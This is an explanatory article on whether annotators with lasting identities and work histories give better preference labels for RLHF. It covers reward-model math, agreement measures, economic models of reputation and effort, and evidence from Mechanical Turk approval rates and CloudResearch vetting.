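# Annotator reputation and label quality in human feedback for training AI systems

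## Preference labels and the people who supply them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of which answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. People called annotators compare two answers to a prompt and record which is better. Each recorded judgment is a preference label. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on many of these labels, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

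Some annotators belong to an anonymous pool, a changing set of people whose labels the developer merges without regard to who gave them. Others are identified repeat annotators, who return under one lasting identity, not necessarily a legal name, and build up a history of completed tasks, approvals, ratings and test scores. It is hard to establish whether the second group gives more accurate and consistent labels, and whether those labels improve the reward model, though it seems natural to expect better labels from them, as shoppers expect better service from a seller with years of good ratings. Much depends on what happens to a label after the annotator submits it, and on what "reputation" and "quality" mean when the task is to choose between two paragraphs of machine-written text.

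### From a choice to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. Annotators first rank a language model's outputs. Developers then combine the rankings where several people have judged the same item, fit a reward model to the result, and use the reward model's scores to adjust the language model.

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert illustrates the first step with a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Answer A is that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A. Annotators normally follow written instructions when they choose. The instructions OpenAI issued for its InstructGPT model in 2022 ran to several pages on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless.

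Annotators may be asked how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie in its early work. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training. A strong preference and a very slight one can therefore end up as the same label. The label is also only relative, so when both answers are wrong, the annotator has recorded only which was less wrong.

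Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its assumption this way: every item has a hidden strength, and the choices people make are a noisy reflection of it. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

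$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, a label for A has a loss of 0.31 and a label for B has a loss of 1.31, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. A label for B shifts the gap between the scores about 2.7 times as strongly as a label for A, because it contradicts the reward model's current prediction. The effect is the same whether the annotator spotted a real flaw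 in A or hit the wrong button.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the annotator, so two labels on the same pair count equally, whoever gave them, unless the developer weights or discards one. There are other reward model designs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public dataset of human preferences, also trains generative reward models that write a critique of an answer before scoring it, but it still treats Bradley–Terry models as the conventional design.

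### Four sources of labels

Microtask platforms split work into small pieces and offer them to anyone who qualifies. The best known was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026 after about two decades. Amazon described it as suited to "simple and repetitive tasks". Customers paid by the task and could hire thousands of workers at short notice. Prolific, which many researchers use to recruit participants, works similarly.

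On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork, a client chooses a worker from a profile and can hire the same person again. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how Anthropic moved from using Mechanical Turk and Upwork to using outside firms that engage and manage the workers for it.

Those outside firms, or vendors, supply the managed workforces that now dominate at the large developers. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026) names Scale AI and Surge AI as typical vendors and reports that they employ vetted experts for difficult judgments. Another vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Vendors deliver the data in stages. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches, with more of the early data wasted while the developer and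 vendor settle what they want.

A vendor that manages its workforce can screen applicants strictly and still do little to keep that workforce stable. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that applicants to these vendors sit a video interview with an AI avatar, and that Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2% of them. One contractor who passed such an interview told bianet that the client soon cut the time allowed for each task, while the number of people on the project tripled.

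The fourth source is a product's own users. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Other products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply, and image generators record which of several pictures a user selects. These users judge answers to their own questions, which paid annotators seldom do. They are also unpaid and unscreened, and they receive no instructions. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as an open question whether labels made in a workplace carry over to end users at all.

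### What "reputation" runs together

Saying that an annotator has a reputation can mean that the annotator has a lasting identity, does repeated work, has a history that others can see, or has a name that the developer knows. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but from the developer's side, each can occur without the others.

| Component | A case where it occurs alone |
|---|---|
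| Lasting identity | Someone opens an account with a permanent worker code, labels one pair and never returns. |
| Repeated work | A contractor labels for the same developer every week, but the vendor strips the worker codes from the files. |
| History others can see | A vendor shows the developer a nameless candidate's past test scores, then delivers that person's only batch unmarked. |
| Known name | An employee from another department helps out for one afternoon, and nobody records which labels were theirs. |

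Real arrangements can combine anonymity with years of repeated work. Krista Pawloski started on Mechanical Turk in 2008, came to rely on it for full-time work, and wrote about the platform's closure in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (In These Times, 2026). Pawloski says workers were supposed to be anonymous both to requesters, the people posting tasks, and to each other. Requesters used pseudonyms too, and workers built a reputation system for them called Turkopticon. It began as a student project in 2008 and came to hold more than half a million reviews of requesters, attached to identities that often hid the company behind them.

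Researchers can also use a worker's history without knowing the worker's name. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling text with AI assistance, recruited on Prolific and admitted only workers with approval rates of 95 to 100%. The platform records this rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that the people who posted them accepted.

### Measuring quality

Three measures are in common use, and they answer different questions.

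The most direct measure of an annotator's reliability is accuracy on gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer that the developer mixes into the ordinary work. An annotator who gets 18 of 20 right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but with so few questions the true figure could plausibly be between 70 and 97%. At 180 out of 200 the range narrows to between 85 and 93%, which is one practical reason to want annotators who stay. The weakness of this measure is that it needs questions with known answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* drew its four test questions from items on which earlier labellers had agreed very strongly. Questions like that will catch a person who isn't reading, but they are too easy to separate a good judge from an average one on the close calls where judgment counts in preference data.

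Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same label to the same item. Raw percentages flatter it, because people with similar habits agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator chose at random but kept their overall rate of each choice. If two annotators each prefer the longer answer in 90 of 100 pairs and agree on 86, the agreement expected by chance is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is then 0.04 divided by 0.18, or 0.22, which is poor despite the 86% observed agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups.

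Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same label when shown the same or an equivalent item again. Swapping the positions of the two answers the second time exposes annotators who always choose the one on the left, because they will contradict themselves. Careful annotators can also change their labels, since, as Lambert points out, preferences drift during labelling and shift with context and framing.

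A developer can estimate agreement in a fully anonymous pool, because Fleiss' kappa does not require the same people to label every item. But measuring an annotator's self-consistency, or accuracy over time, requires knowing which labels came from the same person. Part of the case for lasting identities is therefore that they make these two measures possible.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. For example, two annotators might compare ten pairs of answers to factual questions, where one answer in each pair is correct. The correct answer is the longer one in six pairs, and the longer answer appears on the left in five. Both annotators always choose the longer answer, so they agree on all ten pairs, their kappa is 1, and each would give the same labels if asked again. Their accuracy is 60%. A third annotator checks the facts and gets nine pairs right, with the one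 error on a pair where the longer answer was correct. This annotator agrees with each of the others on only five pairs, for a kappa of zero. A developer who kept only the annotators who agree with each other would drop the most accurate of the three.

"Better labels" has a settled meaning only once the developer has decided what role the annotators play. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about some fact (including what a community believes), or exercise a degree of authority as representatives of the public. Gold labels written by the developer suit the first role. Agreement between annotators suits the first role too, and also the second when the fact doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coyne argues that both measures are unsuitable when annotators stand in for a population, because the developer set out to capture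 the variety of views. A track record based on matching the developer's answers would then count against the people who add something.

### Four ways a history could help

Granting a target, a work history could improve labels by four routes.

A developer can choose better annotators. The Prolific filter does this by changing who does the labelling, without changing how each person works. It requires a record that exists before hiring and predicts how well someone will do the labelling task. A 98% approval rate earned on surveys may be a poor predictor of how well someone compares two explanations of a tax rule.

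An annotator's work history can also give them a reason to take care when nobody is checking, if they expect more work and know that today's labels will affect their chance of getting it. This requires accounts that are hard to replace, because someone who can easily open a new one can escape a bad record. It also requires the prospect of future work good enough to make a record worth protecting, which contractors may reasonably doubt if their project changes its terms after a few weeks.

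Annotators who return can learn from their mistakes, but only if feedback reaches them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed two groups for about a year as they wrote multi-turn conversations for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The seven internal annotators could ask the researchers questions and get immediate, personal replies. The researchers sent feedback for the 40 external annotators in batches to an intermediary, who decided how to pass it on. Both groups could gain experience, but the researchers could be sure that their comments reached the annotators only in the internal group.

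Finally, the developer can measure each annotator's reliability, then give more weight to reliable annotators' labels or discard the labels of those who do no better than chance. This method needs only a worker code to identify each annotator. Annotators don't have to know about it or change how they work, and the developer can apply it to existing data.

If annotators with long records give better labels than newcomers, the careless ones may have been screened out, those who remained may have had more to lose, or they may have learned the task. A raw comparison of the two groups cannot separate these explanations, but a developer needs to know which applies when deciding whether to spend money on screening, steadier contracts or feedback.

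## What economic theory predicts about reputation and effort

Comparing two long answers well takes time, and a developer usually can't tell from the label whether the annotator read them carefully. Economists call this moral hazard: one person chooses how hard to work, and someone else, who can't see that choice, bears much of the harm when effort is low. A reputation can help by making the annotator's future income depend on their current effort. Whether that is enough to make careful work worthwhile depends on what the annotator stands to gain and lose.

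### When careful work pays

Suppose that a shortcut, such as choosing an answer without reading either, saves the annotator time worth $g$. With probability $p$ the developer detects the shortcut and offers no more work. If that future work is worth $V$, the shortcut has an expected cost of $pV$, and the annotator does better to work carefully when

$$g < pV$$

Suppose an annotator can take a shortcut worth $0.50, with a 2% chance of being caught and losing all future work. Careful work then pays only if that future work is worth more than $25, since 2% of $25 is $0.50. Doubling the chance of detection to 4% halves the threshold to $12.50.

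The value of future work to an annotator is the amount by which its pay exceeds what the same hours would earn elsewhere, and it depends on how long the work is likely to last. Suppose a project is worth $5 a week more to the annotator than the next best job. If each week has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the annotator can expect four more weeks, worth $20. At 90%, the annotator can expect nine more weeks, worth $45. If taking a shortcut means losing the project, a shortcut that gains the annotator between $20 and $45 is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. A vendor that keeps ending projects without notice therefore weakens the incentive to work carefully, even if it tracks every label.

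Detection is also harder than the simple condition suggests. If an expert relabels 4% of the pairs and the developer drops any annotator who disagrees, an annotator who flips a coin faces the 2% risk of dismissal in the example, because a coin flip disagrees with the expert half the time. But if careful annotators disagree with the expert on 30% of pairs, they face a 1.2% risk themselves, and guessing adds only 0.8 percentage points. Future work must then be worth more than $62.50 to deter guessing. A real developer would pool many checks before dismissing anyone, but the incentive would still depend on how much care changes the result. Clients often have reasons to give generous ratings, which shrink that difference further.

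### Records that people can abandon

The condition also assumes that a dismissed annotator cannot return. Someone who can open a new account loses only an established annotator's advantage over a newcomer. If starting again costs $10 in unpaid tests and lower pay, a 2% risk of dismissal has an expected cost of $0.20, so the $0.50 shortcut is worth taking however valuable the work is to the annotator.

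*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how easily replaced pseudonyms affect a community. In the model, strangers meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history attached to any name.

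Cooperation is easy to sustain when players have permanent names, because they can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment. The players could in theory deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but a single mistaken keystroke would then end all cooperation.

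What does work is treating newcomers badly. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time, and this makes a fresh name too expensive to be worth having. Genuine newcomers pay the same price although they have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better. (An equilibrium is an arrangement in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone.)

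Unlike the players in this game, the developer and the annotator have different roles, and the developer can dismiss people, so the game's reasoning applies to annotation but its numbers don't. Low starting pay, unpaid tests and small first batches can all serve as dues. An explicit entry fee would serve the same purpose, but Friedman and Resnick point out that when people differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter misconduct by the rich keeps out the poor. This is a serious objection for a workforce recruited across many countries.

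"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors pseudonyms that people can't replace. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one pseudonym for a given setting. With an encryption technique called a blind signature, even the intermediary doesn't learn which pseudonym belongs to whom. A vendor could get much of the benefit more simply by verifying each annotator's identity and giving the developer only a permanent worker code. The argument supports giving annotators lasting identities, but it gives no reason to reveal their legal names.

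### How a long record can weaken effort

People also work hard to convince future employers that they are able. Economists call this motive career concerns, and the standard model comes from Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). A manager's output in period $t$ is the sum of ability, effort and luck:

$$y_t = \theta + a_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Employers see only the manager's output, and at the start neither they nor the manager knows the manager's ability, $\theta$. Pay cannot depend on the current period's output, so employers pay in advance for the output they expect from the manager's record so far. Extra effort raises output, which makes the manager look more able and so raises future pay. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge ability, so it doesn't mislead them, but a manager who eased off would look less able than they are.

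This incentive fades as the record grows, because each new result changes the employers' estimate by less. Suppose their initial belief about the manager is as precise as one period's output. The first result then gets a weight of 1/2 in the updated estimate, the tenth gets 1/11 and the hundredth 1/101. Eventually employers know the manager's ability almost exactly, and effort falls towards zero. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the model without changing its qualitative results.

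Approval rates show the same effect. Suppose a developer admits annotators with an approval rate of 95% or above, and two annotators each have a rate of 98%, one over 50 past tasks and the other over 10,000. The newer annotator would be excluded after two rejections in a row, and the veteran after 316.

This seems to contradict the earlier condition, under which people with good prospects have the most to lose. The two predictions differ because they assume different responses to bad work. A long record gives an annotator more to lose if one detected shortcut ends the relationship, but less if the shortcut is averaged with past work, since one bad entry changes a long record's average less.

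Holmström found that a manager's effort can persist if their ability keeps changing, because old results then go out of date. Effort settles closer to the efficient level when the manager is more patient, ability changes faster and output is a less noisy measure of ability. A developer could imitate this by judging annotators only on recent work. Moving them to unfamiliar kinds of task might have a similar effect, since nobody yet knows how good they are at those.

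A reputation record can still help a developer choose annotators after it has stopped motivating them. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (Tarable, Nordio and colleagues, 2016) models workers with fixed error rates, so reputation cannot affect their effort. In the model, even largely inaccurate estimates of reputation greatly improved results when the requester used them to assign tasks.

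### Paying for measured quality

Holmström's model excludes performance pay, but a developer can offer it. A bonus for passing quality checks can motivate an annotator who expects no further work, because the bonus depends on the current work.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse such contracts for preference labels. In their model the annotator judges a share $q$ of the pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest. The company cannot see $q$. It checks $n$ pairs by comparing the annotator's label with an expert's label, or with the annotator's own label when the same pair comes up again. With either method, the chance that the two labels agree is

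$$\frac{1 + cq}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how clearly care shows up in the check. Coin flips agree half the time whatever the value of $c$. If $c$ is 1, a fully careful annotator always agrees, and if $c$ is 0, careful and careless annotators look identical.

Expert checks have a low $c$ on close calls. If the annotator and the expert would each prefer answer A with a probability of 70%, $c$ is only 0.16, and perfect care raises their agreement from 50% to 58%. Liu and colleagues estimated how many checks a company would need to tell a fully careful annotator from a less careful one. On three of four preference datasets, it would need 100 to 500, even on optimistic assumptions. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to redo a few hundred of them every week.

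They recommend repeated pairs instead, because an annotator's own taste should be fairly stable. If a careful annotator gives the same label 95% of the time, $c$ is 0.9. This advantage depends heavily on careless labels being random, since someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it will pass every repeat check.

The company can add a bonus to base pay if enough checks succeed, or make pay proportional to the share that succeed. Liu and colleagues compare both contracts with an ideal in which the company sees the annotator's care directly. With $n$ checks, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under proportional pay, the fastest rate any contract can achieve, and in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the bonus, which is slower. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 25% of its earlier size with proportional pay and about 44%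 with the bonus. The bonus does worse because an annotator who is almost certain to pass can take less care with little risk of losing it, so effort falls towards the level needed to pass.

These results assume that annotators dislike risk, that extra care becomes no easier as care increases, and that the company knows enough about how hard annotators find it to take care to predict how they will respond to performance pay. The dislike of risk is essential because annotators who cared only about average pay would respond just as well to having one label checked as to having a thousand checked, given the right pay rate. The model also covers a single contract for a fixed number of labels, with no future work and no track record. Performance pay can therefore replace reputation in principle, provided the company can link the labels within one batch to one person.

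In a follow-up paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply the bonus to gold questions. They argue that these questions need nearly certain answers, since otherwise a wrong answer reveals little about effort. The questions must also look like the rest of the work, or annotators will take care only when they spot one. To find candidates, the researchers ran a reward model over a set of pairs and kept those for which its predictions were most certain.

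An experiment tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks were gold questions, which have known correct answers. Those who passed were 92.2% accurate on the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. The other 45 people saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. The gap was smaller in this group, with 90.3% accuracy for those who passed and 83.3% for those who failed.

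The gold questions helped sort annotators, but the experiment can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. Two questions are also very few, because a person flipping coins would pass both a quarter of the time. The paper recommends using from a few tens to a hundred. The researchers chose only pairs with fairly clear answers, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well annotators judge close calls.

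### When agreement is the only test

Close calls are common in preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a set of reward models, describes frequent pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators struggled to decide which answer was better. When there is no right answer to check against, a developer may judge annotators by how often they agree with each other. Annotators who know this have a reason to report what they expect others to choose.

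Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use product ratings to illustrate the problem, and their numbers work equally well for preference labels. Suppose each pair has a longer and a shorter answer, and pairs come in two equally common kinds. In one kind, 85% of careful annotators prefer the longer answer. In the other, 45% do, so careful annotators prefer the longer answer 65% of the time overall.

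An annotator who reads a pair and prefers the shorter answer has inconclusive evidence that the pair is of the second kind. The chance that the next annotator prefers the longer answer is still 54%, so if agreement earns money or a better record, the annotator does better by reporting "longer". Among honest colleagues, someone who always reports "longer" without reading anything agrees with the next person 65% of the time, while a careful and honest annotator agrees only 62.5% of the time. A reputation system based on agreement would therefore rank the careful annotator lower.

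Miller and colleagues propose a method called peer prediction. The developer treats each label as evidence about what another annotator will say, turns it into a forecast, and pays according to how good the forecast was. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect the highest score when the forecast matches their true beliefs. One such rule gives the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. For the annotator who prefers the shorter answer, the choice looks like this:

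| Report | Forecast that the next annotator says "longer" | Score if the next says "longer" | Score if the next says "shorter" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shorter" (honest) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| "Longer" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

An honest answer now has the higher expected score, even though the next annotator is still more likely to answer "longer". The developer can add a constant to the scores so that nobody receives negative pay, and can multiply all the scores to compensate annotators for their effort.

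That multiplier may have to be large. In this example, reading carefully and reporting honestly improves the expected score by only 0.024 points compared with always reporting "longer". If careful reading costs $0.50 of the annotator's time, each point must be worth about $21. The pay for reporting "longer" on a single pair would then vary by almost $19, depending on the next annotator's report. Averaging the scores against several other annotators makes pay depend less on luck, but it cannot remove the uncertainty about which kind of pair it is.

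The method also makes strong assumptions. The developer must know how common each kind of pair is and how annotators tend to respond to it, and the annotators must share those beliefs. They must also care only about their average pay, unless the developer adjusts the payments for risk. Even then, honesty is an annotator's best strategy only if they expect the others to be honest. If everyone always reports "longer", each person scores −0.34 per pair, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest, and nobody gains by deviating alone. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude like this.

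In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) approaches the same problem by also asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If annotators expect 25% to prefer the shorter answer and 35% do, "shorter" scores well despite being the minority view. People maximise their expected score by answering truthfully, even if they believe they are in the minority.

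Differences in taste make peer prediction even harder. If some annotators consistently favour brief answers and others thorough ones, the developer needs a separate forecast for each type. Miller and colleagues suggest inferring a rater's type from past ratings, which requires linking those ratings to a lasting identity.

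## Approval records as a guide to careful work on Mechanical Turk

Before hiring a worker on Mechanical Turk, requesters could learn almost nothing about the quality of that person's past work except through the approval rate. A rejection lowered a worker's rate and meant they weren't paid for the task. Amazon didn't show requesters individual rates, but it let them set a minimum, and many researchers kept the default of 95%. Social scientists have tested this filter since the early 2010s, mostly with surveys. Their results show how well a simple work history can predict careful work and how it can stop doing so.

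### The 2014 experiments

Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014) recruited 694 workers in the United States, 458 with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates. Everyone filled in personality questionnaires for 50 cents. About 70% of each group also received three attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should get right. One asked which sports the worker liked, but the long paragraph before it contained an instruction to skip the question. Another asked whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.

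Of the workers with high approval rates, 97% passed all three checks, compared with 66% of those with low rates. About one in six low-rated workers reported having had a fatal heart attack.

The researchers also looked at how consistently people answered questions about the same trait. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with $k$ questions,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

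where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to question $i$ and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. If everyone clicks at random, the answers are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, alpha approaches 1.

In a second experiment, all the workers had approval rates of at least 95%, but half had completed 500 or more tasks and half 100 or fewer. Alpha came out higher for the workers with better or longer records on every questionnaire:

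| Questionnaire | Approval above 95% | Approval below 95% | 500 or more tasks | 100 or fewer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Enjoyment of thinking | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Wish to appear virtuous | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The gaps on the self-esteem questionnaire were small, and low-rated workers who passed the checks did about as well on it as high-rated workers. Adding checks made no detectable difference to the data from high-rated workers. Peer and colleagues concluded that researchers could filter by approval rate and drop the checks. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* gave psychologists a rule based on the two experiments: workers should have an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 500 approved tasks.

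The second experiment gave some early reasons for caution about relying on approval records. Peer and colleagues used new attention checks, and only 80% of the workers with long records and 71% of those with short ones passed them all. Some of the new checks were harder, including one that required simple arithmetic, but the familiar checks in the first experiment had probably made experienced workers who recognised them look more careful than they were. The researchers had also hoped to include workers with approval rates below 90%, but they found only about 30 in ten days, even after raising the pay, while 537 workers with high rates signed up in less than two days.

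Both experiments compared people who already differed, so they can't separate selection from incentives or practice. A requester who only wants to choose good workers doesn't need that distinction.

### What a longer record adds

A worker with 950 approvals from 1,000 tasks is a safer choice than one with 95 from 100, as the Psychonomic Society pointed out, although both have a rate of 95%. The reason is sampling error. If every task has the same chance $p$ of approval, independently of the others, the standard error of a rate measured over $n$ tasks is

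$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A worker with 95% approval over 100 tasks could plausibly have a long-run rate anywhere from 89 to 98% (standard error 2.2 percentage points). Over 500 tasks, the plausible range narrows to 93 to 97% (standard error 1.0 point).

The length of a worker's record matters most when their long-run approval rate is near the threshold. Suppose a worker would earn approval for 90% of their work in the long run. After 100 tasks, they have about a 6% chance of showing a rate of 95% or better through luck. After 500 tasks, the chance is below one in 5,000. Long records are therefore better for choosing workers, although they may motivate workers less, as Holmström's model predicts.

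Workers with longer records were still less likely to give suspect responses in 2020. That July, researchers surveyed 409 people with approval rates of at least 95% and looked for warning signs such as suspicious internet addresses, improbable combinations of personal traits and failure to enter a date when asked. By their broadest definition, about 35% of all responses were suspect, compared with roughly 10% of those from people who reported more than 1,000 completed tasks. These workers also finished much faster than people with 500 to 1,000 tasks, so some of their advantage may have come from practice at surveys.

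An approval rate can mislead even when sampling error is small. A record of 5,000 tasks gives a very precise estimate of how often requesters approve someone's work, but that rate is a poor guide to the quality of the work if requesters approve nearly everything.

### When requesters stop rejecting work

Peer and colleagues thought low-rated workers might be scarce either because the approval system had driven careless people off the platform or because generous requesters were inflating everyone's record. They considered the first explanation more likely, but later evidence favours inflated records.

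Much of the evidence on approval records comes from CloudResearch, a company whose tools many academics used to run studies on Mechanical Turk. Of the researchers who used these tools, 49% had never rejected a submission, and another 38% had rejected less than 1%. Across 40 million submissions, researchers rejected 0.5%, though studies of careless answering usually find that 8 to 12% of survey responses are poor.

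These figures imply a very weak filter. If 10% of submissions are bad and requesters reject 0.5% of the total, they catch at most one bad submission in 20. A worker's expected approval rate is then

$$1 - br$$

where $b$ is the share of their work that is bad and $r$ is the share of bad work that requesters reject. With $r$ at 5%, someone who submits nothing but bad work can expect an approval rate of 95%, which is the usual threshold. Requesters presumably reject blatant nonsense more often than this, so the worst offenders would do less well. But a worker who is careless a third of the time would have little to fear.

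Requesters have good reasons to be lenient. Checking a survey response takes time, and paying for a doubtful one usually costs less than a dollar. Many university ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold payment. A requester who rejects honest work by mistake treats the worker unfairly and may get a bad review on Turkopticon. Each requester takes on this work and risk alone, while an accurate record mostly benefits other people who hire the worker later. Ratings on freelance marketplaces have inflated too.

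Matherly (2019), in *A panel for lemons?*, examined the problem directly in five studies with a total of 1,875 Mechanical Turk workers. The title refers to George Akerlof's "lemons", bad used cars that buyers can't tell from good ones. Matherly found that requesters had a positivity bias when evaluating work, so workers looked alike unless they were at the very top of the approval scale or held special status markers. He recommended requiring a 99% approval rate instead of 95%.

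The arithmetic above supports this advice, but only for long records. If requesters catch one bad submission in 20, a worker whose submissions are bad half the time has an expected approval rate of 97.5%. That worker has about a 28% chance of showing 99% or better after 100 tasks, and almost no chance after 1,000. But few workers qualify. CloudResearch found fewer than 3,500 US workers on the whole platform with 99% approval and at least 1,000 tasks.

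Matherly's tasks were largely subjective, which Matherly acknowledges may have made them less sensitive to differences in quality. Preference labels have the same problem. A requester can see that a transcription is wrong but has little basis for rejecting a choice between two reasonable answers. Approval rates earned on preference work would probably be even less informative than those from simpler tasks.

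### A private record of tested performance

CloudResearch built an alternative to the approval rate. It let researchers bar a worker from their future studies without rejecting work already submitted, and it looked for workers whom several researchers had barred. It also gave workers test surveys, drawing on a large stock of questions so that nobody saw the same ones repeatedly, and checked for technical warning signs, such as software that fills in forms automatically or one device attempting the same survey twice. Using these checks, the company sorted about 165,000 workers into an approved group of roughly 100,000 and a blocked group of 65,000.

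A preregistered study published in 2023 tested this vetting with 300 people from the approved group, 300 from the blocked group and 300 who met the usual standard of 95% approval and at least 100 completed tasks. Everyone took the same survey, which included passages to read, attention checks and some odd questions, such as how much they would pay for a soda. Answers to the soda question were as high as $780,000.

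| Measure | Approved by CloudResearch | Usual 95% threshold | Blocked by CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions correct, out of 6 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Would pay more than $20 for the soda | 3% | 19% | 36% |
| Admitted looking up answers when asked not to | 3% | 15% | 26% |

Careless answers also changed what the survey appeared to show about human behaviour. In one well-known experiment, people give higher estimates of Chicago's population if they first consider whether it is more than five million than if they first consider whether it is more than 200,000. The effect appeared among the approved workers and those who met the usual threshold, but not among the blocked workers.

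Five of the six authors worked for CloudResearch, which sells access to its vetted workers, so they had an interest in a good result. However, they registered their plan in advance and published their data, and the differences are large. A more basic limitation is that the company had vetted people with much the same kinds of question that it then used to judge the vetting. The results show that people who had answered surveys carelessly before were likely to do so again, but they don't show that the approved group would be better at any other kind of work.

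The paper's claim that Mechanical Turk's approval system is useless goes further than its data. The study had no group of workers with low approval rates, so there was no way to test whether the rate still carried any information. The data did show that meeting the usual threshold was no longer enough to ensure careful work, since only 72% of the people who met it passed every attention check.

CloudResearch's vetting worked better than the approval rate, even though both are records attached to lasting accounts. CloudResearch tested workers itself and collected researchers' complaints without requiring researchers to refuse workers payment. An annotation vendor could similarly test annotators with gold questions that resemble the preference labeling it needs.

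### One account, several possible workers

All this assumes that the person who earned an approval record is the one now using it. In 2018, researchers noticed a surge of nonsensical survey answers on Mechanical Turk, and many blamed bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, analysed 38 studies and traced the problem to people outside the United States who masked their location to take surveys meant for Americans. They found that this fraud had recently increased but wasn't new. One survey in August 2018 applied the usual filter, admitting only workers with approval rates of at least 95%, yet about 20% of its 2,000 responses came from internet addresses that were foreign, blacklisted, duplicated or missing. A good approval record therefore didn't guarantee that researchers knew who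 was using the account.

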